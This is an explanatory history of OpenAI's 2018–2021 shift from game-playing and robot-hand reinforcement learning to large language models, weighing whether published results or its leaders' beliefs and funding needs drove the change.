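# OpenAI's shift from game and robotics reinforcement learning to large language models, 2018–2021

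## What OpenAI built with games and robots, 2016–2019

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its most visible early projects trained programs to play video games and control a robot hand. Between 2018 and 2021 it moved its main effort to large language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Accounts differ on who drove that change and why, and any explanation has to be consistent with what the earlier projects did and did not achieve.

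That older work relied on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error and strengthens the actions that earn reward. In Pong, an early table-tennis video game, for example, a program receives the picture on the screen and moves its paddle up or down, at first at random. It is never told where the ball will land, but it gets +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. After a batch of games, an algorithm adjusts the program so that moves that tended to come before won points become more likely. Researchers call the program an agent, its rule for choosing actions a policy, and the game or machine it acts in an environment.

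This kind of agent doesn't need human examples because it generates its own data by playing. With a fast simulator and enough computers, it can gain more experience than a person could in many lifetimes. OpenAI hoped this would take it a long way towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who led the robotics team and later disbanded it, recalled in a podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?*, that the team had thought it could go "very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning". His colleague Jack Clark expressed a similar view at the time, when he announced an OpenAI release in his newsletter, *Import AI* (2016). He suggested that the new strategic battleground was environments and computation, rather than data,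 which was generally considered the crucial resource.

### Universe

OpenAI released Universe, a software platform, on 5 December 2016. It put each game, website or application behind a remote desktop. The agent received the screen's pixels up to 60 times a second and sent back keystrokes and mouse movements, as a person at a computer would. OpenAI stressed in *Universe* (2016) that this worked for any program without access to its code. The first release had about a thousand environments, most of them Flash games, along with some Atari games and small browser tasks such as clicking a given button or answering an email in a mock mail program.

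OpenAI could not get rewards directly from games running on a remote desktop, so it trained a separate neural network to read the score off the screen. At launch, only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had a working reward.

OpenAI wanted to build a single agent that could use its past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly, which it called "a major step towards general intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told MIT Technology Review that the main product would be a general-purpose learning algorithm, which could then be applied to robotics or language. But a network that had learned to find its way through one 3D maze was "completely lost" if the maze changed colour, the researcher José Hernández-Orallo told Scientific American (2016).

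Early results were modest. An agent learned a sped-up version of Pong in an hour and scored +17 out of a possible 21, while human players scored −11. Agents also learned some racing games. On some browser tasks, trial and error rarely produced anything useful, so OpenAI had the agent imitate human demonstrations instead. OpenAI said that solving Universe as a whole was far beyond existing techniques. It hoped for progress like that on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which error rates had fallen from 28% to 3% in six years.

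Sixteen months later, in *Retro Contest* (2018), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been able to get good results from Universe, for three technical reasons. The environments ran asynchronously, so a game carried on whether or not the agent had responded. They ran only in real time, and reading the state of a game off the screen was often unreliable. The documentation in the code repository, OpenAI's *Universe*, warned that an agent could not take "thinking breaks", and a notice there now directs users to the successor, Gym Retro. The real-time limit probably hurt most, because OpenAI was betting on agents learning from large amounts of experience, and a simulator that runs no faster than a person plays sets a low limit on how much experience each copy of a game can provide.

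OpenAI used Gym Retro, which ran old console games directly, for a contest in which algorithms trained on some levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* and were then tested on levels not used in training. Each algorithm got about 18 hours of play on each new level. People got one hour, after two hours of practice on the training levels, and still scored far higher, so better software had not closed the gap. Training on the old levels first nearly doubled the score of OpenAI's own algorithm, so some experience carried over, but only from one part of a game series to another.

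### OpenAI Five

Unlike Universe, a project that began within weeks of its release concentrated on one very hard game. Dota 2 is an online strategy game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Zaremba thinks that Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, suggested it. He told Gradient Dissent that the idea was to pick a game so complicated that progress would be undeniable. Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, gave a different account in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017). He said the team went down the list of the most popular games on the streaming site Twitch and took the first that ran on Linux and let outside software control it. League of Legends, at the top, did neither. The two accounts could both be true, since the team may have checked whether a suggested game was feasible, but Brockman was speaking within a year of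 the choice and Zaremba was unsure of his memory.

The first version played a simplified one-against-one game. An engineer spent three months writing a bot by hand, and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, which beat the handwritten bot after a week or two of work. They used self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. At The International, the game's annual championship, in 2017, the professional player Pajkatt beat the bot by making an early item purchase that it had never encountered in self-play training. To fix this, the team made the purchase appear occasionally in practice games. When OpenAI let a crowd of visitors play the bot on about 50 machines, they found many other weaknesses.

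OpenAI Five, the full five-player system, used the same method on a far larger scale. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) explains why the game is hard. A match lasts about 45 minutes and involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with roughly 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. Each team sees only the part of the map near its own units. At any moment, a player has between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions.

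OpenAI trained the system by having it repeatedly play Dota 2 against itself on thousands of processors. The newest policy played both sides in 80% of games and faced an older version in the other 20%. Every fourth frame, the neural network received about 16,000 numbers describing information available to a human player, such as positions and health, and returned an action. Universe had required pixels as input, but OpenAI dropped them here because drawing every frame would have required many times more computing power. Five copies of the network, which had about 159 million parameters, each controlled one character. Rewards depended on winning and on intermediate events such as gathering resources or losing a character, and the system subtracted whatever the other side had earned.

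A second group of machines used these games to improve the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between gathering experience with the current policy and adjusting that policy to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. It also keeps each new policy close to the last one, which prevents a single lucky batch from undoing what the network already does well. Schulman and colleagues recommended it largely for its simplicity. The Dota team had considered several alternatives, and PPO was the first to show any learning. OpenAI later used PPO on language models.

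In a game this long, it is hard to tell which action earned a reward, so the system gives later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. Berner and colleagues define the horizon, roughly how far ahead the agent takes rewards into account, as H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. With γ at 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. Lengthening it to 6–12 minutes made a trained agent stronger, which suggests that plain reinforcement learning could handle much longer plans than many had expected.

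The run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, with 180 days of actual training, and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. A petaflop/s-day is a day of calculation at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so the total comes to nearly 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Brockman put the experience at 45,000 years of play, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019). Much of the training went into working out how to set up the problem. The team changed the network or the game version every week or two and carried the agent's skills over each time, a procedure it called surgery. It later trained a new agent from scratch on the final design, which used only 150 petaflop/s-days and beat the original in over 98% of games.

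In 2018 OpenAI Five won a public best-of-three match against a team of very strong players, four of whom had played professionally, but lost the third game after the audience deliberately chose a bad set of characters for it, according to OpenAI. At The International that year, it lost to paiN Gaming and then to a group of Chinese players, according to Player.One. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) noted that the system had previously beaten good professionals in private but lost its live matches against them.

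OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. The wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Without those games, its win rate was about 99%.

OG lost at a reduced version of Dota 2. The system could play 17 of the game's 117 characters, and OpenAI had removed items that let a player control several units at once. Handwritten rules decided the order in which characters bought items and learned abilities. The network also received all the visible information at every step, while a human has to click around the map to find it, though Berner and colleagues doubted that this made much difference. These limits narrow the result, but a policy that had learned by playing against itself still beat the best team in the world.

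People inside OpenAI were surprised by how little new science this took. Zaremba told Gradient Dissent that some people there had thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end, but that existing methods then worked extremely well at sufficient scale. Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the 2017 bot, had told Y Combinator that machine learning science took up perhaps a few person-weeks of that project and the rest was engineering.

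### The robot hand

A video game is already software, so it serves as its own simulator. A physical robot is slow, breaks, and cannot practise for thousands of years, so OpenAI's robotics team trained its policies entirely in simulation. It then moved them to a physical five-fingered hand, built by the Shadow Robot Company, with 24 joints.

No simulator matches the world exactly, so a policy trained in only one version of physics tends to exploit its quirks and then fail on the robot. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) addressed this with domain randomization, which varies a simulator's physics and appearance so that what a system learns there also works on a real robot. Across practice runs, the block's mass ranged from half to one and a half times its normal value, and friction varied by 30% either way. Gravity shifted a little, commands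 arrived late, and lighting and surface textures changed. Because the policy had a memory, it could infer the conditions of each run in the first seconds and adjust.

The first task for the system, which OpenAI called Dactyl, was to turn a block in the robot hand to one requested position after another. OpenAI trained it with the same software as OpenAI Five, including PPO, without modification. Randomization made learning much slower. Training took about 100 years of simulated experience, or 50 hours of real time, compared with 3 years, or an hour and a half, without it. Over ten trials on the physical robot, the policy trained with randomization managed a median of 13 successful rotations in a row before the hand dropped the block or got stuck, while a policy trained without it managed a median of zero. In simulation the median was 50, the most that the test allowed, so much of the gap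 between simulation and the physical robot remained. The system failed almost entirely with a ball.

A Rubik's Cube is much harder to handle and to simulate because it has moving parts and jams if its faces are out of line. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that automates the randomization. Training starts in a single simulated world that matches measurements of the robot. The algorithm repeatedly sets one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. It widens the range if the policy does well enough and narrows it if the policy does badly, so the simulated worlds become more varied only as the policy learns to handle them.

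The cube policy trained for several months and gathered about 13,000 years of simulated experience. By comparison, Akkaya and colleagues give 40,000 years for OpenAI Five, slightly less than Brockman's figure. They tested the cube policy ten times on the same randomly chosen scramble. In each trial, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which is as difficult as solving it and easier to set up.

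| Policy and sensing | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-tuned randomization, sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic randomization, months of training, sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy, cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The full scramble took 26 quarter turns, about as many as any cube can require, and reaching the halfway mark took 15. Most scrambled cubes would need a number between the two. The 20% success rate came from two successes in ten trials, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The better results also depended on a special cube that measured the angles of its own faces. With an ordinary cube and cameras alone, the hand never completed the full sequence.

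One objection to the title "Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" is that the neural network did not work out how to solve the cube. A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, computed the list of moves, and the network learned only how to carry them out with the hand's fingers. Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that finding the moves is easy with existing software, and write that "the key problem is thus about sensing and control". This is a good defence of the research, because handling the cube was the unsolved part and the paper clearly explains the division of labour. It is a weaker defence of the title, which can still suggest that a machine taught itself the puzzle. The success rates limit the result more seriously than the use of a solver does.

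The hand was most impressive at coping with change. It kept turning the cube's faces when it wore a rubber glove, when some of its fingers were tied together, and when researchers poked the cube with a plush giraffe, although the team did not measure how well. The team did measure performance in simulation, where the policy flipped the cube faster as a trial went on, slowed down when researchers wiped its memory, and then recovered. But such skills could be fragile. When the team's older block-turning policy was run on the robot again after hardware changes, its median number of rotations fell from 13 to 2.

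### Where this left OpenAI in late 2019

Part of OpenAI's early bet had succeeded. With enough simulated experience, an existing algorithm had beaten the world champions at Dota 2, a difficult game, and the same software had trained a working, if unreliable, robot hand. Berner and colleagues hypothesised that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams that computers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Dota 2 met the simulation requirement from the start, but the cube task met it only after OpenAI had built a simulator, and even then most full attempts on the real hand failed. Much of the economically valuable work in OpenAI's definition of AGI does not meet it, because no simulator exists for that work.

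The other part, an agent that uses its experience on new tasks, had hardly advanced since Universe. OpenAI Five could play only one game, with 17 characters. The hand could adapt to a slippery cube or a broken joint, but these were variations on a task it had practised for thousands of simulated years, and even switching from a block to an eight-sided prism had required more training. The clearest gain across tasks that OpenAI had reported from this work was still from 2018, when practice on some levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* helped an algorithm play others.

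## The case that data and results decided it

Wojciech Zaremba said he closed OpenAI's robotics team mainly because of a lack of data. Most kinds of work have no simulator to generate data, but text already exists in enormous quantities, and a model trained on it can attempt many tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. Zaremba gave this explanation in 2021, after the decision, but OpenAI had already published the language results behind it between 2017 and 2020.

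Those results came from pretraining, the general stage of training before any adaptation to particular tasks. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make the token that actually came next more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because the text itself supplies the correct answers. The model also gets feedback on every prediction, whereas an agent playing Pong may make dozens of moves before it wins or loses a point.

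### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict Amazon product reviews one character at a time. Training was a single pass through 82 million reviews and took about a month on four graphics processors. Without changing the network, they then trained a simple classifier on its 4,096 internal values to judge whether sentences from film reviews were favourable. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time on a standard test, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, which combined 30 models. It needed only 232 labelled examples to match that system, which had used 6,920.

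One of the 4,096 values tracked the reviewer's opinion almost by itself. On a separate set of film reviews, it gave 92.3% accuracy alone, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 together. When the researchers held it at a positive or negative value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews to match. The network was trained without any labels for opinion. It probably learned to track opinions because whether a reviewer liked a product helps to predict the next words.

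In *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI said it was "very surprised" that a model trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had learned to represent sentiment. It suggested that learning such features was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next, and that the same approach might work for video.

The evidence for such a broad idea was still thin. The classifier's accuracy on reviews of restaurants and other businesses rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew 10,000-fold, and it ended slightly below that of a method that counts words and short phrases. Radford and colleagues called this a "capacity ceiling" and partly blamed the narrow training text, since product reviews rarely discuss hospitality or atmosphere. They proposed larger models and more varied text.

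In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest found that removing the sentiment neuron barely affected a classifier, and that 100 randomly chosen neurons did better than the sentiment neuron. Their result undermines the idea that the network stored sentiment in one place. It does little to weaken the case for pretraining, because random neurons could hardly do so well unless the network had spread what it learned about sentiment across many neurons.

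### GPT and GPT-2

The next model used a transformer, a neural network design published by Google researchers in 2017. The review model was a recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries a running summary forward, so it tends to lose details from much earlier in the text. A transformer can draw directly on any earlier token within a fixed window. OpenAI later found that recurrent networks predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but were worse at predicting later ones.

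Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced GPT in 2018 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it by training the whole network further on labelled examples of one task at a time. The tasks included answering school exam questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. GPT beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks. It scored 86.5% at choosing the right ending for a short story, compared with 77.6% for the previous best. It did worse than an existing system on one small dataset of about 2,500 examples, scoring 56% against 61.7%.

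GPT used nearly the same network for every task, whereas earlier systems were often designed for just one. In 2017, two of GPT's creators, Radford and Sutskever, had thought it unrealistic that a model trained on novels would preserve the exact sentiment of a review. But GPT, which was pretrained only on books, scored 91.3% on the film review test after fine-tuning.

GPT still needed labelled data for each task. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the paper on its successor, explained that a system that learns from examples needs hundreds or thousands of them to generalise well. A system meant to generalise across tasks might therefore need that many separate datasets, which people would struggle to make.

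OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI called it a direct scale-up of GPT, with 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT had. OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted. This time OpenAI tested the model without fine-tuning, by giving it text to continue. Web text happens to include examples of many tasks, such as questions followed by their answers, so a model that learns to predict it gets some practice at those tasks.

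GPT-2 set records on several tests that resembled its training. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, up from the previous record of 63.7%, though people score over 92%. It fell well short of specialised systems at translation, summarisation and answering questions. It also described impossible events, such as fires burning under water, and usually needed a few tries to produce a good passage. GPT-2 was promising because one model could attempt all these tasks without training for any of them. OpenAI expected its performance to rise with more compute and data.

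### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues quantified that expectation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020). They trained many transformers, the largest about the size of GPT-2, and measured each one's loss, its average prediction error on text held back from training. The loss for a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token, so a confident correct guess has a loss near zero.

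The loss fell along a power law as parameters, data or compute grew, provided that the other two didn't limit the loss. For compute, the formula is L = (C<sub>c</sub>/C)<sup>0.050</sup>, where L is the loss, C is the compute and C<sub>c</sub> is a fitted constant. It applies when the model is the best size for each compute budget. The formulas for parameters and data have the same form with different constants and exponents.

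| What increases | Exponent | Effect of a tenfold increase on the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 0.076 | × 0.84 |
| Training data | 0.095 | × 0.80 |
| Compute | 0.050 | × 0.89 |

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00. With ten times the compute, the loss falls to 3.00 × 10<sup>−0.050</sup>, or about 2.67. The model's typical probability for the correct token rises from 5.0% to 6.9%. The improvement is steady but small, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

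Researchers could accept small returns because they were predictable. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a laboratory could train a series of small models, draw the line through their losses and extend it to estimate a much larger model's loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that this can be done before anyone commits to an expensive run. Design also carried less risk, because the network's exact shape hardly mattered. One model could have 40 times the width-to-depth ratio of another of the same size, with only a slight effect on the loss.

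Kaplan and colleagues also advised using ten times the compute to train a model about five times as large on only twice as much data. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) revised this advice, recommending that model size and data grow in equal proportion. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat the much larger GPT-3 by training on more text. OpenAI had therefore overestimated the value of model size relative to data, but the later work gave no reason to doubt that more compute would help.

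It was harder to know whether a lower loss justified its cost. Kaplan and colleagues said that researchers still had to find out whether it led to better performance on useful language tasks. They had no solid theory of why the laws held, and they knew that the trend had to level off, since nobody can predict text perfectly. By their equations, it would break down at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They also warned that a smooth curve could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. Researchers could therefore use the laws to forecast a larger model's prediction error, but not which abilities it would have, and the laws did not directly concern general intelligence.

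### GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested both the trend and its usefulness. They trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3, on 300 billion tokens each. Most of the text came from a web crawl, which they filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. The models' design was almost the same as GPT-2's. The power law continued over another hundredfold increase in compute, with at most a slight deviation.

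The researchers also changed how they gave the model a task. In a method called few-shot learning, they put worked examples, typically 10 to 100, before a question and let the model continue the text. The model's parameters stay the same, so switching from translation to arithmetic only requires typing a different prompt.

The table compares GPT-3's accuracy, in per cent, with that of the best earlier systems, most of which had trained specifically for the task.

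| Test | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | Best earlier system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| StoryCloze (ending of a short story) | 83.2 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation) | 78.9 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

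The scores are uneven, and GPT-3 also did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. But GPT-2 had scored only 4% on Natural Questions, and on most tests scores rose fairly smoothly with model size. The benefit of examples also tended to grow with size. Critics had pointed out that doubling a model's size brought a gain of only 1.5% on LAMBADA, and had called further expansion of hardware and data "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues used GPT-3's result on that test to answer them.

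These numbers warrant some caution because a bug in the filtering left some test questions in the training data, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues estimated that the overlap had little effect on most results, and they marked or withheld the doubtful ones. They also left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its pretraining.

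With Universe, OpenAI had hoped to develop AI that could use past experience on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-3 did some of this in text. People could ask it to unscramble words, add three-digit numbers or use an invented word in a sentence. Nothing in the games and robotics work had come close to this range. This contrast is the best evidence for the view that results decided the shift to language models, and it dates from before OpenAI closed its robotics team.

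Outsiders also noticed the effect of scale. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

### Why the robotics team closed

OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper. Zaremba revealed this on a podcast the following summer, and a spokesperson then told VentureBeat that the company had made the decision "last October". *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) covered the story on 20 July 2021, so "last October" meant October 2020.

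Zaremba told Gradient Dissent that OpenAI's methods worked extremely well where data was plentiful, and that a lack of comparable data had held robotics back. He now believed that pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and that other techniques could follow. Predicting the next word builds internal representations that let a model do many tasks straight away.

Zaremba saw video as one possible way around this. A model that understood video well should be much easier to train to handle objects. But a word carries a lot of meaning in a few bits, while a few seconds of video contain a huge number of pixels, so training on video would take orders of magnitude more compute. The resulting models would probably also be so large that it would be difficult to use them to control a robot in real time. He preferred fields with one or two obstacles, and robotics had several.

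He still believed in the robotics team's approach, was proud of the technology and said that a robotics company would have continued the work. He said that if he ran one, he would hire many people to operate robots by hand, record a million movements and train a model to imitate them. But OpenAI's goal was AGI, and he thought some components needed for that were missing.

The podcast's transcript is machine-made, and in places VentureBeat's version of the same remarks differs from it:

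- The transcript has OpenAI able to "make or check on the progress" when it has data. VentureBeat has "gigantic progress", which makes more sense and is probably what Zaremba said.
- In the transcript, unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning are two methods that both work well. VentureBeat inserted the word "using" between them, which wrongly suggests a single method.
- In the transcript, Zaremba would have continued if OpenAI were a robotics company or if its mission were different. VentureBeat runs the two conditions together, so that being a robotics company would have meant a different mission.

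Both versions contain the claims that matter most here, about the shortage of data and the low cost of pretraining.

Zaremba gave no calculation for the figure of 100, and neither robots nor language models have IQ points whose cost could be measured. GPT-3 was certainly not cheap in total. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which comes to roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3, nearly five times as much compute as OpenAI Five used. The claim is plausible only as a rough judgement about capability per unit of compute. GPT-3 could attempt dozens of kinds of task, but there is no common scale for comparing them with beating the world champions at Dota 2.

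Zaremba was also explaining his own decision about nine months later, when GPT-3's success was obvious. That gave him a reason to make the choice look more clear-cut than it had felt at the time. But his account is more credible because he volunteered that the choice had been hard and sad, and because he still defended the approach he had abandoned.

OpenAI's spokesperson gave VentureBeat a slightly different reason, saying that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, led to faster progress in its reinforcement learning research. This method adjusts a pretrained model using rewards derived from people's judgements of its outputs. That fits Zaremba's view that other techniques could follow pretraining, but the spokesperson mentioned neither pretraining nor a shortage of robot data.

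The published results explain why language looked like the better investment, but they don't fully explain why OpenAI closed the robotics team instead of running both lines of work, as it had since 2017. Zaremba explains the closure by citing the need to focus, and how much focus a laboratory needs depends on its money, its people and what its leaders believe.

### Karpathy's verdict on Universe

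Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left for Tesla in 2017, later reached a similar conclusion. In October 2025, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the years when everyone did reinforcement learning on games were "all a bit of a misstep". He said he had always doubted that games would lead to AGI, because he wanted something more like an accountant, which deals with the real world. His own project, part of Universe, was an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, and he now considers that extremely early as well.

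According to ishankhire's *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a listener's summary, Karpathy's reason was that an agent clicking at random almost never earned a reward, and that it first needed a basic representation of the world, which came only with the pretraining of language models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, concluded more generally that researchers had tried to build agents before the groundwork existed.

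Karpathy was speaking nearly a decade later and had left OpenAI before it closed the robotics team, so he did not witness that decision. His explanation does fit the trouble that OpenAI reported with Universe's browser tasks in 2016. It is convincing about why the agents failed, but much less convincing as a criticism of the people who tried to build them, because no pretrained model capable of filling the gap existed at the time.

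## The case that leaders' beliefs and the need for money decided it

OpenAI's language results looked convincing by late 2020, but its leaders had been planning for enormous computers since 2017. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), attributes this to a shared belief system. She told Brodsky in *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’* that Ilya Sutskever thought a large enough neural network with enough data would eventually develop humanlike intelligence. Sam Altman, a co-founder who became chief executive in 2019, saw scaling as the fastest path to dominance, and Greg Brockman concentrated on the engineering. If Hao is right, OpenAI used the language results to decide where to apply a strategy it had already chosen, and a laboratory with different leaders could have responded to the same results differently.

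Hao reported part of this in February 2020, before GPT-3 existed, in a profile of OpenAI for MIT Technology Review based on three days at its office and nearly three dozen interviews. She wrote that some researchers think AGI needs an entirely new paradigm, while others think the techniques already exist and need to be scaled and assembled. Most fall in between, but she placed OpenAI almost exclusively at the "scale-and-assemble" end. Her book draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI staff, as well as memos and Slack messages, though the company gave her little direct access, according to The Nation (2025).

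In a forum discussion, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, several people sympathetic to OpenAI complained that the profile's tone was much harsher than its findings. But one commenter conceded that OpenAI exaggerated, and pointed to an announcement about Microsoft's investment that made building AGI sound almost certain. That supports Hao's account of how confident OpenAI's leaders were.

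### When Sutskever became convinced

Sutskever's view of computing power changed within about 18 months. In February 2016 he wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas", and that massive computer clusters helped but "play a less important role". In July 2017 he wrote that neural networks, the simplest old idea in AI, had been right all along and had needed modern hardware. He suggested that all past failures might have happened because computers were too slow.

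Dota 2 seems to account for much of the change. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that each experiment on the one-on-one game used more than 1,000 processor cores, and that adding more improved the results. The five-player game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He also estimated that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, with little gained from running many at once. Sutskever became more confident in scale after seeing experiments, although only with games, and this weakens the idea that OpenAI's leaders simply started out believing in it.

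His forecasts went far beyond those experiments. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment with the right algorithm might have a real chance of producing AGI. He estimated that the hardware needed for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. Three years later, OpenAI was about to close its robotics team. A few months of progress on one video game could not justify these predictions, so Hao has good grounds for calling the attitude a belief.

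The emails also contain the founders' research plans.

| Email | Computing power | Route to AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sutskever, June 2017 | Ten times as many graphics processors (GPUs) within two months | Self-play, "a key path to AGI" |
| Sutskever, July 2017 | From 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible | Finding the right algorithm in a competitive simulation with many agents |
| Brockman, January 2018 | Custom hardware and a massive data centre within three years | Self-play, "validated by Dota and AlphaGo" |
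| Altman, December 2018 | A deal to move from Google's computers to Microsoft's | Dota, robot hands and language, with no single route named |

AlphaGo was the program that DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, had used to beat the best human players of the board game Go. Radford's review-writing network was public by the time of the second email, but Sutskever did not mention it there. He listed problems that still needed new ideas, such as how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another. Pretraining later helped with that problem. The email's only mention of language was a prediction that there would be convincing chatbots within three years.

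In December 2018, six months after the first GPT paper, Altman told Musk about "fast progress on language". He hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot within a year. In the same message he promised a last Dota tournament, a set of robot hand demonstrations and an attempt to mount two hands on two arms. He was adding language to the existing plan and had not yet dropped anything for it.

OpenAI (2024) published these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while Musk was suing the company. OpenAI chose them to show that he had wanted a for-profit company under his control, and it blacked out some passages, including one directly after Altman's remarks on language. The comments on research are incidental to that dispute, so OpenAI probably did not choose them to tell a story about language models. For the same reason, the fact that the 2017 emails don't mention language models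 is only weak evidence that nobody was discussing them.

### The people behind the language models

Alec Radford was the first author of the papers on the review network, GPT and GPT-2. He did this work while Sutskever and Brockman were telling Musk that self-play was the way to AGI. Wojciech Zaremba told Gradient Dissent that OpenAI's staff had some shared beliefs about what general intelligence would require, but that people "mostly choose projects on their own", which helps to explain how this could happen. Language modelling therefore looks more like a researcher's project that leaders later adopted than one they ordered.

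Sutskever was closer to the language-model work than his emails to Musk suggest. He was an author of all three of those papers, and the podcast Clearer Thinking introduces him as the leader of OpenAI's research and one of the architects of the GPT models. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues call Sutskever an early advocate of scaling up this kind of model and credit Radford with first showing that language models could learn from a few examples. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, both physicists, had predicted that a giant language model would keep improving. Brown and colleagues name Dario Amodei as the person who designed and led the research.

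Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to his website. He left at the end of 2020 and co-founded a rival company, Anthropic. He has explained several times how he came to believe in scale, and his accounts differ.

Amodei described his early observations of scaling to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. While working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, he tried adding layers to a network, training it for longer and giving it more data, and the results improved in very consistent ways. At first he assumed this was peculiar to speech. Then, shortly before OpenAI began, Sutskever told him that models "just want to learn", and between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same pattern in one field after another, including Dota and robotics.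 Amodei thought robotics only lacked data, though many people regarded it as a counterexample.

He already had an abstract idea that a model could learn almost anything by predicting text, since finishing a sum, for example, requires some arithmetic. Radford's GPT convinced him, because its results after fine-tuning suggested that a language model was "halfway to everywhere".

In 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, about a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he had argued that clever new methods matter much less than a few basic things: the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, a goal that can keep driving improvement, and numerical stability. Language models were only one of his examples, along with robotics and the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo and Dota. He dated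 the document to 2017 but also said that GPT had just come out, which was in mid-2018, so he is probably misremembering by some months.

He was also less certain than this suggests. He told Patel that in 2019 he still gave scaling perhaps a 50% chance of leading where he hoped. He told the investment firm a16z that GPT-2 was what gave him confidence. It could read five English sentences with French translations and then translate a sixth.

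These accounts are consistent if Amodei believed in scale generally by 2017 and became confident about language through GPT and GPT-2. He now runs a company whose reputation rests partly on his foresight, so he has a reason to date his belief early but none to admit to even odds in 2019. That admission also supports Hao's case, because someone who thinks an idea has a 50% chance of working can reasonably bet on it, as OpenAI did, or leave it alone.

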